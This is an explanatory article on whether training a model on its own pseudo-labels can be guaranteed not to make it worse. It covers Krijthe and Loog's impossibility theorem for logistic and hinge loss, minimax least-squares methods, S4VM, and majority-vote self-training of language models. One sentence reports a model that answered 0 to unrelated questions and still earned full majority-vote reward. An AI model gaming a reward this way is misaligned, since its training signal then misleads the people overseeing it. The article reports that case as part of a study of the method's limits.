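# Can training a model on its own unlabelled outputs be guaranteed not to make it worse?

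## What self-training is and what a guarantee would have to promise

Self-training is a family of machine learning methods in which a model learns from its own answers. Supervised learning needs labelled data, which pairs each input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it. Labelling takes money and expert time, but unlabelled inputs are often plentiful. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one to try to get a better model than the labelled set alone would give. Self-training is one of its earliest forms. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) traces it to a pattern recognition machine that Scudder described in 1965. The method filled in the missing labels with the machine's own predictions, now called pseudo-labels, and then refined the machine on them.

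*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the usual procedure. A classifier first learns from the labelled examples. It then predicts a label for each unlabelled input, and the predictions whose confidence exceeds some threshold are added to the training set as if they were true labels. A new classifier learns from the enlarged set, and the steps repeat until no unlabelled input is left or none clears the threshold. The threshold matters because if every input received a predicted label, or pseudo-label, in the first round, retraining would produce a classifier that performs like the initial one. A low threshold lets in wrong pseudo-labels, and a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased because it comes from few labels.

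Most such methods assume some relationship between inputs and labels, for instance that inputs in the same cluster share a label. Mey and Loog (2020) point out in *Semi-supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* that when the assumption fails, adding unlabelled data may produce a worse model than leaving it out.

### The loop in a language model

A language model writes by drawing each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose a model is trained on arithmetic questions that have no answer key. In one round of self-training, the model produces, say, eight answers to each question, a rule selects or scores them, and a training step makes the favoured answers more probable. The next round starts from the changed model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes one such rule, which takes the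 most frequent final answer as the label and rewards every sample that agrees with it. Earlier work had typically done this for a single round. The 2025 paper uses the rule in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, and recomputes the majority answer as the model changes.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, define the strictest version, a closed loop. The procedure receives a set of questions and a base model, and every solution, score and reward has to come from that model. If M₀ is the base model and Pₜ is the training data that model Mₜ₋₁ generated and judged in round t, then

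Mₜ = Finetune(Mₜ₋₁, Pₜ).

The classical procedure keeps the true labels in the training set through every round, whereas the closed loop has no true labels. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, point out that each update also changes the pool of candidate answers from which the next training signal comes, so a right answer that has become rare is harder to recover later. Other designs are not fully closed. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, distinguish intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own confidence or agreement with itself, from external ones, which come from something like a program run or a proof checker.

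Two arithmetic questions will serve as a running example. When asked for 17 × 6, the model gives the correct answer, 102, in 60% of tries and 92 in the rest. When asked for 8 + 4 × 5, it tends to add before it multiplies, so it answers 60 in 70% of tries and the correct 28 in the other 30%. A rule that rewards the majority answer will usually favour 102 and 60. There is no way to tell from the samples alone that 60 is wrong, and it has a larger majority than 102.

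### Scores, margins and losses

Much of the theory of safe semi-supervised learning concerns linear classifiers, which are simpler than language models. A linear classifier that checks sums, for example, could use the label y = +1 for a correct sum and y = −1 for an incorrect one. It represents each sum as a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight from a list w, and adds the products to get a score, xᵀw. The sign of the score is the prediction, and its size indicates the classifier's confidence. The margin, m = y·xᵀw, is the true label times the score, so a score of 2 gives a margin of 2 on a correct sum and −2 on an incorrect one. The error rate is the share of inputs with a negative margin, ignoring scores of exactly zero.

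Training rarely minimises the error rate directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every sign as it was, so the error rate gives no hint about which way to move. Training minimises a smoother penalty instead, a surrogate loss. Three of them matter for what follows:

| Loss | Formula | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
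| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Logistic and hinge loss never rise as the margin grows, so they are called decreasing losses. Squared loss rises once the margin passes 1, so it is the same for a correct classification with margin 3 as for a wrong one with margin −1. This looks like a defect, and it affects what anyone can prove.

A surrogate loss and the error rate can move in opposite directions. For example, if three sums have margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2, one is misclassified and the hinge losses total 2.2. An update that moves all three margins to 0.1 removes the error but raises the total hinge loss to 2.7.

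Logistic loss is a special case of log loss, the most natural measure for a language model. Log loss applies to any model that assigns probabilities to answers, and equals −ln p when the model gives the right answer probability p. If the classifier treats 1/(1 + e^(−xᵀw)) as the probability that a sum is correct, its log loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is the logistic loss. Confident mistakes produce a large log loss. The loss is 0.51 at p = 0.6 and 3.91 at p = 0.02, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

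### One update, several verdicts

Researchers who test language models on reasoning mostly report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is. For a single question with probability p of a right answer,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting an observed success rate into this formula underestimates pass@k on average. The standard remedy is to draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k of the n samples includes at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct answers in eight samples, this gives a pass@4 of 0.79, while putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the original formula gives 0.68.

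Now let the arithmetic model go through an update that rewards the majority. Suppose that the probability of 102 rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and that the probability of 28 falls from 0.30 to 0.02 because 60 takes nearly all the rest. Averaged over the two questions, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 45.0% | 48.5% | better |
| Error rate of the most probable answer | 50% | 50% | unchanged |
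| pass@8 | 97.1% | 57.5% | worse |
| Log loss | 0.86 | 1.98 | worse |

The model has become more likely to answer correctly on a single try. But it now almost never gives the right answer to one of the questions, so someone who planned to draw eight answers and check them by hand would be better off with the old model.

Real training runs show the same split. Zhou and colleagues applied majority-vote training to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, using the questions of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On those problems, pass@1 rose from 67.4% to 79.3% while pass@16 fell from 89.6% to 83.2%. After training on the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@1 for that competition rose from 10.0% to 16.7% and pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two figures can be equal only if the model gets each question right almost always or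 almost never.

A model's accuracy and the quality of its probabilities can move in different directions, even when true labels are available. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on verified answers makes models severely over-confident, and that existing methods for optimising accuracy and calibration together (calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of right answers) trade one against the other. Pass@k, in turn, doesn't measure how varied a model's solutions are. It depends only on p, so two models with the same p get the same pass@k for every k, as *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

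The training reward cannot replace these measures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that answered 0 to unrelated science questions and earned the full majority-vote reward each time.

### What "no worse" has to specify

Researchers have called methods "safe" after proving quite different things about them. Schmutz and colleagues collected the definitions. One method comes with a proof that its accuracy on the given unlabelled inputs never falls below that of the supervised classifier, provided that the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few inputs. Another guarantee is a lower loss on the training data, and a third is a smaller variance of the fitted model once the data set is large enough. None of these guarantees implies the others, and none covers accuracy on new questions, which a user might take "safe" to mean.

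Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, judge a classifier by the surrogate loss it was built to minimise, because an improvement in error rate might come from an implicit change of loss function rather than from the unlabelled data. This is a sensible way to isolate what unlabelled data contribute, but it means that a theorem about logistic loss, positive or negative, does not establish whether pass@1 will get worse.

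A guarantee also depends on which inputs it covers. A transductive guarantee, such as Krijthe and Loog's, covers a fixed set of inputs, usually the ones used in training. They argue that it is still relevant to new inputs, because a growing unlabelled set comes to resemble the distribution those inputs will come from. That gives little assurance for a language model trained on a few dozen questions. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the 2024 AIME, its pass@1 rose on that exam but fell from 5.5% to 4.6% on the 2025 edition. Performance on new inputs can also improve. Qi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 4B in a closed loop on logic puzzles about two or three people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, and its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. A held-out test set, made up of labelled examples not used in training, can detect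 either outcome afterwards, but a guarantee would have to rule out a decline beforehand.

A guarantee also needs a baseline. In semi-supervised learning this is normally the classifier trained on the labelled data alone; for a language model it is the model before the update. Comparing two trained models with each other can mislead, because one can beat the other without improving on the starting model. Rath and colleagues compared two ways of training a small model on its own answers, using a checker to identify the correct ones. On hard competition problems, reinforcement learning clearly beat fine-tuning on the model's shortest correct solutions in pass@1. But reinforcement learning brought no significant gain over the starting model, while fine-tuning lowered the score by 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

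We must also specify how reliably the guarantee holds. D is the updated model's loss minus the baseline's loss on the chosen inputs, so D ≤ 0 means "no worse". D depends on the true labels of the unlabelled inputs, which are unknown.

- A worst-case guarantee requires D ≤ 0 for every possible labelling, that is, for every complete assignment of answers to the unlabelled inputs.
- A high-probability guarantee requires D ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, for some small δ.
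- A guarantee in expectation requires only that D averages zero or less over such draws.
- An asymptotic guarantee concerns the limit of ever more data, and may be silent about any particular finite data set.

These guarantees differ widely. An update rule that lowers the loss by 0.1 nine times in ten and raises it by 0.5 the tenth time is safe in expectation, because the average change is −0.04, but the person with the tenth data set still gets a worse model. Krijthe and Loog chose the worst-case form because only it rules out degradation with certainty for the data a user actually has. Comparing error bounds, the ceilings that learning theory places on a model's error, is not enough either, because, as Mey and Loog note, a lower ceiling for the semi-supervised model does not show that its actual error is lower.

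In the arithmetic example, if the only possible answers to each question are the two the model gives, there are four labellings. The update cuts the average log loss from 0.43 to 0.04 if 102 and 60 are correct, but raises it from 1.06 to 3.45 if 92 and 28 are correct. Doing the sums shows that neither labelling is the true one, but the update rule uses only the samples, so the update is not worst-case safe.

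Leaving the model unchanged passes every test above, whatever the measure, the inputs or the labelling, because D is then always 0. A guarantee of no harm is therefore easy to obtain and worthless by itself, so the standard must also include some chance of improvement. Krijthe and Loog require the new classifier to do no worse than the baseline under every labelling and strictly better under at least one. They proved that no procedure can meet this requirement for linear classifiers with a decreasing loss.

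## The impossibility theorem for logistic and hinge loss

The theorem compares two linear classifiers on the same data. One comes from training on the labelled points alone, and the other is whatever a semi-supervised method proposes instead. Krijthe and Loog define the first as the weights w₀ that minimise the training loss

R(w) = Σ φ(yᵢ·xᵢᵀw) + λΩ(w).

The sum is over the labelled points, and φ is the surrogate loss, such as logistic or hinge loss. The last term is an optional penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and the constant λ sets its strength. The penalty discourages extreme scores based on a few labelled points.

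Suppose there are also U unlabelled points. Each of them has a number qⱼ between 0 and 1, which Krijthe and Loog call its responsibility, for the extent to which it counts as a +1. The loss on all the data is then

R(w, q) = R(w) + Σ [qⱼ·φ(xⱼᵀw) + (1 − qⱼ)·φ(−xⱼᵀw)],

where the sum runs over the unlabelled points. If qⱼ = 1, only the loss for the label +1 counts, and if qⱼ = 0, only the loss for −1. A labelling is therefore a list of U zeros and ones. There are 2^U such lists, and for the true one R(w, q) is the ordinary training loss that someone with all the labels would minimise. The difference from the baseline is

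D(w, q) = R(w, q) − R(w₀, q).

A method is safe, in the worst-case sense, if its weights w₁ satisfy D(w₁, q) ≤ 0 for all 2^U labellings.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem assumes that φ is a decreasing loss and that w₀ is the only minimiser of R. Under these assumptions, no w₁ has D ≤ 0 for every labelling and D < 0 for at least one.

To prove it, suppose that a method proposes weights w₁ for which D is negative under some labelling. Then w₁ differs from w₀, since otherwise D would be zero. The change in loss has these parts:

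- M = R(w₁) − R(w₀) is the change on the labelled points, including the penalty. It is positive because w₀ is the only minimiser of R.
- Aⱼ = φ(xⱼᵀw₁) − φ(xⱼᵀw₀) is the change on unlabelled point j if its true label is +1.
- Bⱼ = φ(−xⱼᵀw₁) − φ(−xⱼᵀw₀) is the change on the same point if its true label is −1.

Because φ is decreasing, if the move from w₀ to w₁ raises a point's score, the loss for +1 cannot rise and the loss for −1 cannot fall, so Aⱼ ≤ 0 ≤ Bⱼ. If the move lowers the score, Bⱼ ≤ 0 ≤ Aⱼ. Suppose an opponent sees both classifiers and then chooses the labels, giving −1 to each unlabelled point whose score rose and +1 to each whose score fell. Every unlabelled point then adds zero or more to the loss, and the labelled part adds M, which is positive. D is therefore positive under this labelling, so the method is not safe.

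The proof does not depend on how w₁ was obtained, so it applies to self-training with any confidence threshold, to more sophisticated methods, and to weights chosen at random. It also assumes nothing about the inputs. A conference reviewer of Krijthe and Loog's paper pointed out that they could be features from the last layer of a neural network.

The theorem can fail without the uniqueness condition. Take hinge loss with no penalty and a single labelled point, x = 1 with y = +1. Every weight from 1 upwards gives zero loss, so training might return w₀ = 3. An unlabelled point at x = 2 then has a score of 6, and its loss is 0 if the label is +1 and 7 if it is −1. Lowering the weight to 1 still gives zero loss on the labelled point, but the unlabelled point now has a score of 2, with a loss of 0 or 3. The change is a safe improvement, because it leaves the total loss the same under one label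 and reduces it by 4 under the other. A penalty on the squared weights prevents this by leaving only one minimiser. A strictly decreasing loss such as logistic loss also prevents it, as Krijthe and Loog note, because any change in an unlabelled point's score then raises the loss under one of its two labels.

### A worked example

The smallest case of self-training with logistic loss has one weight w, one labelled point and one unlabelled point. The labelled point is x = 1 with y = +1. Without a penalty, the loss would keep falling as w grew and would have no minimiser. Adding the penalty (0.2689/2)·w² puts the minimum at w = 1, where the slope of the logistic loss, −1/(1 + e) = −0.2689, cancels the penalty's slope of +0.2689.

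The unlabelled point is x = 2. Its score is 2, so the classifier predicts +1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Self-training turns this prediction into a pseudo-label of +1 and retrains on both points. The new minimum is at a weight of about 1.30, which raises the predicted probability to 93%. The losses change as follows:

| Part of the loss | w = 1 | w = 1.30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled point | 0.313 | 0.240 | −0.073 |
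| Penalty | 0.134 | 0.229 | +0.094 |
| Unlabelled point, if truly +1 | 0.127 | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Unlabelled point, if truly −1 | 2.127 | 2.679 | +0.552 |

The first two rows together give M, which is about 0.021. The total loss falls by about 0.035 if the pseudo-label is right and rises by about 0.57 if it is wrong. The opponent in the proof would make the label −1.

Even if the pseudo-label has exactly the 88% chance of being right that the classifier gives it, retraining on it raises the loss on average. The average change is 0.88 × (−0.035) + 0.12 × 0.573, a rise of about 0.038. Retraining treats a probability of 88% as certainty, and the rare large increase in loss outweighs the frequent small decrease. For the average change to be zero, the pseudo-label would have to be right about 94% of the time, so the classifier would have to be under-confident.

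The update doesn't change any predictions. Both weights are positive, so both classifiers predict +1 for both points and have the same error rate whatever the true labels are. The update does harm only by changing the confidence of those predictions.

### One soft labelling that defeats every update

In Theorem 1, the opponent chooses the labels after seeing the update. Krijthe and Loog's second result removes this advantage. It allows soft labellings, in which each qⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1, and shows that under a single one, q*, every departure from w₀ raises the loss.

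The first step is to collect all the classifiers that training on R(w, q) can produce as q varies. Krijthe and Loog call this the constraint set. In the example, training with q = 0 gives a weight of about −0.34, training with q = 1 gives 1.30, and values of q between 0 and 1 give all the weights in between, including the original weight of 1.

Lemma 1 covers the case where w₀ belongs to the constraint set. It assumes that R is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and so has at most one lowest point. By the definition of the set, w₀ minimises R(w, q*) for some q*. Strict convexity makes w₀ the only minimiser, so every other classifier w has a higher loss under q*, which means that D(w, q*) > 0.

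Lemma 2 shows that for a decreasing convex loss w₀ always belongs to the set, and gives a formula for q*. Let s = xᵀw₀ be the score of an unlabelled point under the original classifier, and let φ′ be the slope of the loss. At w₀ the slope of R is zero, because w₀ minimises R. Adding the unlabelled point with responsibility q adds

[q·φ′(s) − (1 − q)·φ′(−s)]·x

to the slope. For w₀ to remain the minimiser, this has to be zero, which happens when

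q* = φ′(−s) / (φ′(s) + φ′(−s)).

A decreasing loss never has a positive slope, so the numerator and denominator have the same sign and q* lies between 0 and 1. If both slopes are zero, any q works. Each point can have its own q*, so the construction works for any number of unlabelled points. It requires the two slopes to exist, which rules out points exactly on the corner of the hinge loss.

Theorem 2 combines the lemmas. If φ is decreasing and convex, R is strictly convex and the slopes exist, then no classifier has D ≤ 0 for every soft labelling and D < 0 for at least one. Safety under soft labellings is equivalent to safety under hard labellings, although Krijthe and Loog describe it as harder to achieve because there are more labellings to satisfy. D changes linearly with each qⱼ, so its maximum is always at a hard labelling, and a classifier that is safe under every hard labelling is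 also safe under every soft one. The main gain from Theorem 2 is that it gives q* explicitly.

For logistic loss the slope is φ′(m) = −1/(1 + eᵐ). The denominator in the formula then equals −1, and

q* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

which is the classifier's own predicted probability. In the example it is 0.88. This has two consequences. Retraining a logistic classifier on its own probabilities, instead of on hard pseudo-labels, returns exactly the classifier it started from. And if those probabilities are correct, then every update raises the expected loss on these points, whether it makes the classifier more confident or less. The rise of 0.038 in the example is one instance. A cautious update that lowers the weight to 0.7 does no better, with an average rise of about 0.043.

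Hinge loss gives a different q*. When the score is between −1 and 1, a region called the margin, both slopes are −1 and q* is one half. For example, a score of 0.5 gives a hinge loss of 0.5 under one label and 1.5 under the other, while a score of 0.8 gives 0.2 and 1.8. The average is 1 in both cases, so a point with equal weight on both labels doesn't push the score in either direction. When the score is above 1, q* is 1, and when it is below −1, q* is 0. These points already have zero loss under their predicted label. Self-training a support vector machine, the standard classifier based on hinge loss, therefore does nothing if it adds only points with scores beyond the margin, and only less confident pseudo-labels can change the classifier.

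The logistic version of q* is a more believable description of the world than the hinge version. We can reasonably hope for a well-calibrated logistic classifier, but it would be strange if every point inside a support vector machine's margin were equally likely to have either label and every point outside it had a certain label.

### Why the loss covers all the points

Krijthe and Loog measure the total surrogate loss on the labelled and unlabelled points because training would minimise this loss if all the labels were available.

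Dropping the labelled points from the measure would change the result. Mey and Loog summarise the theorem in terms of the unlabelled points alone, saying that some labelling of them makes the semi-supervised classifier worse on those points. This version also holds for logistic loss, since any change in a score raises the loss under one of the labels, but it can fail for hinge loss. For example, lowering a score from 2 to 1.8 reduces the hinge loss from 3 to 2.8 if the label is −1 and leaves it at zero if the label is +1. This would be a safe improvement on the unlabelled points alone, and it is ruled out only because R rises.

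Krijthe and Loog keep λ the same for both classifiers, so that the effect of a weaker penalty isn't mistaken for a benefit of unlabelled data. The example shows how easily that could happen. If the loss is measured without the penalty, the update from 1 to 1.30 lowers the average loss by about 0.056 when the 88% belief is correct, instead of raising it by 0.038. This is because the penalty was keeping the weight below its best fit to the labelled point, so increasing the weight for any reason improves that fit. With the unlabelled point at x = 0.1, the same increase would lower the unpenalised loss under either label. A smaller λ would have produced the same gain without unlabelled data. Still, the theorem doesn't show that every update could raise the unpenalised loss.

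Choosing surrogate loss over error rate is more contentious. Loog, Krijthe and Jensen (2015) defend the choice at length in *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance*. They argue that a lower loss means the fitted model is closer to the one that a fully labelled data set would give, which is the least one could ask of unlabelled data. When a model is too simple for the data, its error rate can rise even as the number of correctly labelled training examples grows, so a general guarantee about error rate seems impossible without strong assumptions. They also doubt that error rate is the true goal in most applications, where some mistakes matter more than others.

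Their experiments used eight standard two-class data sets. They trained two simple classifiers on between 4 and 100 labelled examples, added as many as 2,048 unlabelled ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 random draws. One semi-supervised method, which forces the estimated class averages to agree with the average of all the data, improved the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data) in all 24 comparisons, but its error rate got significantly worse in at least three. Self-training lowered the error rate overall on only one data set, and not convincingly, and its log-likelihood also fell on some data sets. These classifiers model the inputs as well as the labels, so the theorem does not apply to them, but the results support the claim that the surrogate loss behaves more regularly than the error rate.

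An update can also lower the total loss while raising the loss on almost every point, if it greatly reduces the loss on a few outliers. Krijthe (2018) warns of this in *Robust semi-supervised learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the theorem.

### The dispute over worst-case safety

The three NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of Krijthe and Loog's paper accepted the mathematics but doubted its importance. One objected that the proof labels the points after the fact, giving negative labels to exactly the points that the new classifier scores more positively, and thought the result unlikely to bear on real problems. Another called the result correct but weak, because a worst-case analysis ignores the nature of the problem and the distribution of the examples. The third found the definition of safety "very stringent and fairly non-standard" and preferred work that gives conditions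 under which unlabelled data help with high probability. Two reviewers wrote that the authors' response had not changed their minds.

The first objection has some merit. If self-training makes a classifier more confident in all of its pseudo-labels, the opponent in Theorem 1 chooses the labelling that makes every pseudo-label wrong. A decent classifier won't mislabel all of a thousand unlabelled points.

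But an update can do harm even if no adversary chooses the true labels, through ordinary errors at the rate the classifier itself predicts. Suppose that the example has 100 unlabelled points at x = 2 instead of one. Retraining with all of them labelled +1 raises the weight to about 2.82 and the predicted probability to 99.6%. The total loss then rises if four or more of the 100 pseudo-labels are wrong. The original classifier gave each pseudo-label an 88% chance of being right, which implies about 12 errors. If that probability is correct and the labels are independent, the chance of three or fewer errors is about 0.16%.

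Krijthe and Loog also argue that the labellings they consider are less pessimistic than they look, because the test is the difference in loss from the supervised classifier, not the loss itself. The worst labelling is therefore one that favours the baseline. In the one-point example, when an update lowers the weight from 1 to 0.7, the loss on the unlabelled point is 1.62 if the label is −1 and only 0.22 if it is +1. The worst case in the theorem is still +1, the more likely label under the baseline, because the update does worse than the baseline with that label.

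They mainly reply that only a worst-case guarantee gives certainty. Krijthe concedes that this is a "rather extreme view" of safety and that one could instead ask for improvement in expectation over data sets or labellings.

For logistic loss, Theorem 2 limits even this weaker option. D is linear in q, so if the labels of the unlabelled points are random, the expected change in loss is D evaluated at their probabilities. A rule guaranteed to cause no expected harm whatever those probabilities are must therefore cause none when they match the classifier's own predictions, which is possible only if it leaves the classifier unchanged. The theorem still allows improvement on average over data sets, because the labelled examples then vary too and the supervised classifier is usually somewhat wrong. It is also compatible with a 2008 result for logistic regression by Sokolovska and colleagues, which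 Krijthe and Loog discuss. That result shows that when the model does not match the data, a particular use of unlabelled inputs gives estimates that vary no more than the supervised ones, though the guarantee is only asymptotic.

The criterion is strict, but some methods can meet it for losses that are not decreasing, such as squared loss. The criterion therefore does distinguish between methods, and its strictness alone does not explain the impossibility for logistic and hinge loss.

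It is less clear how often the worst case matters in practice. Krijthe cites a 2009 study by Goldberg and Zhu, who tuned two semi-supervised methods using only the data a practitioner would have. The methods did better than supervised learning in most cases but worse in a significant number. Krijthe considers it an open question whether such a conservative approach is necessary in practice or mostly of theoretical interest, and suggests a large comparison across data sets and methods to settle it.

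One possible way forward is to stop requiring safety on every data set and assume that labelled and unlabelled points come from the same distribution, which the theorem does not assume. Another is to assume something about the labels, which leaves fewer labellings that a method has to be safe against. Krijthe warns that a label assumption strong enough to make the unlabelled data useful might also have improved the supervised classifier, so a fair comparison has to let the baseline use the same assumption.

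## Two exceptions: squared loss and a restricted set of labellings

The impossibility proof works because, with a decreasing loss, no change in a point's score can lower the loss under both labels. With squared loss, some changes can, because the loss is smallest at a score of 1 for a point labelled +1 and at −1 for a point labelled −1. If the score is 2, for example, lowering it slightly reduces the loss under either label.

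### The minimax construction

Krijthe and Loog turn this observation into a method, which looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of max over q of D(w, q),

which means the classifier whose worst-case change in loss is as low as possible. The result is never above zero, because keeping the original weights w₀ always gives D = 0.

To see when the result is below zero, suppose the opponent chooses q first and the learner then trains on it. If w₀ lies outside the constraint set, training on a soft labelling never produces w₀, so the learner can do better than w₀ whichever q the opponent chooses. Sion's 1958 minimax theorem applies because D is convex in w and linear in q, so the order of the two choices does not change the result. Some single classifier must therefore have D < 0 under every labelling, which is more than a safe improvement requires.

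For logistic and hinge loss, w₀ is always in the constraint set, so the method returns it unchanged. For squared loss, keeping w₀ in place requires the responsibility q* = (s + 1)/2, where s is the score of the unlabelled point. This is valid only if s lies between −1 and 1.

Theorem 3 extends the result to any number of unlabelled points. It covers losses that do not increase as the margin grows to 1 and strictly increase beyond it, and it assumes that the loss on all the data is strictly convex. If every unlabelled point lies outside the margin, with a score above 1 or below −1, then the minimax classifier differs from w₀ and improves on it. Shrinking all the weights by a tiny fraction moves every unlabelled score towards zero, which lowers the loss under either label. Because w₀ minimises the loss on the labelled points, that loss is flat at w₀ and rises by much less than the unlabelled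 loss falls.

Krijthe and Loog concede that this condition is strong and prove weaker ones for squared loss. If there are no more unlabelled points than features, and no point is a linear combination of the others, a single point outside the margin is enough. If there are more points than features, an average squared score above 1 is enough. But if every score lies within the margin, w₀ belongs to the constraint set and no safe improvement exists. A heavy penalty keeps scores small, so a classifier trained with one may gain nothing.

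### A squared-loss example

Suppose there is one labelled point, at x = 1 with label y = +1, and no penalty. The supervised weight is then w = 1, which gives zero loss, and an unlabelled point at x = 2 has a score of 2.

Training on both points with responsibility q gives w = 0.8q − 0.2, so the reachable weights range from −0.2 to 0.6. Reaching the original weight of 1 would require q = 1.5. For any weight below 1, the worst case is a true label of +1, which changes the total loss by (5w − 1)(w − 1). This change is negative for every weight between 0.2 and 1, and lowest at w = 0.6.

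| True label of the unlabelled point | Total loss at w = 1 | Total loss at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 9 | 5 |

Ordinary self-training reaches the same weight here, because its pseudo-label of +1 amounts to q = 1. But it is not always safe under squared loss. If the unlabelled point is at x = 0.5, its score of 0.5 lies within the margin, and retraining on the pseudo-label +1 raises the weight to 1.2. The total loss falls by 0.05 if the pseudo-label is right and rises by 0.35 if it is wrong. The minimax method would leave the weight at 1.

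Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Projected Estimators for Robust Semi-supervised Classification*, give a geometric proof that the method is safe. They measure the distance d between two classifiers by comparing their scores on all the points, labelled and unlabelled, and adding up the squared differences to get d². Let w* be the classifier that training with all the true labels would produce. For squared loss, the total loss of any classifier w is

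loss(w) = loss(w*) + d(w, w*)².

w* is unknown, but it must be in the constraint set because the true labelling is one of those that define the set. The set is convex, so moving from w₀ to the nearest point in it cannot increase the distance to any of its members, including w*. The loss therefore cannot rise. This nearest point is also the minimax solution. In the example, 0.6 is the reachable weight closest to 1.

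### Lower loss but more errors

The update from 1 to 0.6 only reduces a score that was already positive and doesn't change the predicted class of either point. Krijthe and Loog raise the objection that the gains may come from a region where squared loss approximates the error rate poorly, and so be of no use for classification. They reply that least-squares classifiers generally have decent error rates in ordinary supervised learning, comparable to those of support vector machines.

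The example is too simple to test the objection fully, because with a single weight the boundary between the classes is always at x = 0. Adding a constant term, so that the score is a + bx, lets the boundary move. Suppose two labelled points are at x = 0 with y = −1 and one is at x = 1 with y = +1. Least squares fits them perfectly with the score −1 + 2x. An unlabelled point at x = 5 gets a score of 9, far outside the margin.

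The minimax method chooses the reachable classifier closest to the original, which comes from giving the unlabelled point the label +1. Its score is about −0.53 + 0.35x. This lowers the unlabelled point's score to 1.24, but it also lowers the score at x = 1 from 1 to −0.18, so the classifier gets that labelled point wrong.

| True label at x = 5 | Squared loss before | Squared loss after | Errors before | Errors after |
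|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 64 | 1.9 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| −1 | 100 | 6.8 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Under both labels, the update lowers the squared loss by more than 90% but adds an error. A method can therefore be guaranteed not to raise the squared loss and still be certain to raise the error rate on the same data.

*Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (Krijthe and Loog, 2015) reports more favourable results on real data sets for implicitly constrained least squares, a less cautious relative of the minimax method. This method searches the same constraint set but picks the classifier with the lowest squared loss on the labelled points alone, so the worst-case proof no longer applies. The paper proves that the method's expected squared loss on new data is never higher than the baseline's, but only for a model with a single numerical input and no constant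 term, when the distribution of the inputs is known exactly.

They ran the method on 16 data sets with few labels, usually five more than the number of input features, and repeated each experiment 100 times. To two decimal places, the method's average error rate on held-out data was never above that of the baseline, supervised least squares. On two sets of digit images, the average error rate fell from 42% to 20%. But the method did worse than the baseline in 75 of the 1,600 individual runs, including 25 of the 100 on a data set called Transfusion. Self-training did worse than the baseline in 261 runs, 83 of them on a diabetes data set.

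However, the baseline was weak, because least squares without a penalty is unstable when there are barely more labelled points than features. A supervised support vector machine with a penalty had error rates of 8% and 14% on the two sets of digits, well below the 20% for implicitly constrained least squares. Krijthe and Loog warn against comparing the two methods directly because only one has a penalty. But the missing penalty is also a reason to suspect that some of the benefit came from stabilising the baseline, which a penalty could have done without unlabelled data.

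### Ruling out labellings

Restricting the opponent's choice of labellings may allow a safe improvement even for a decreasing loss. In the logistic example with 100 unlabelled points at x = 2, retraining lowered the total loss as long as at most three pseudo-labels were wrong. Ruling out every labelling with four or more errors would therefore guarantee that this update lowers the total loss.

Krijthe and Loog suggest a mild restriction of this kind for least squares, which is to exclude labellings whose class proportions are very unlikely given the labelled data. This would shrink the constraint set and so allow larger improvements, but with a small chance of excluding the true labelling.

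A guarantee about accuracy on the unlabelled points requires restricting the possible labellings, whatever the loss. Otherwise the baseline's predictions might all be correct, and changing any of them would lower accuracy. Li and Zhou (2011), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, obtain such a guarantee by assuming that the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few inputs. Earlier semi-supervised support vector machines made the same assumption and searched for the single best such boundary, called a low-density separator. But several very different separators often fit a handful of labelled points equally well, and choosing the wrong one can substantially reduce accuracy. Li and Zhou's safe version, S4VM, keeps a varied set of separators and treats each as possibly correct.

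It compares each proposed set of predictions y with those of the supervised support vector machine. If candidate t were true, some of the changes would correct an error and others would introduce one. S4VM chooses the y that maximises

min over t of [corrected(y, t) − λ·introduced(y, t)],

where λ sets how heavily new errors count. The proof of safety is short. Keeping the supervised predictions gives a value of zero for every candidate, so the best y has a value of at least zero for all of them. If the true labelling is on the list and λ is at least 1, then y corrects at least as many errors as it introduces, and accuracy cannot fall.

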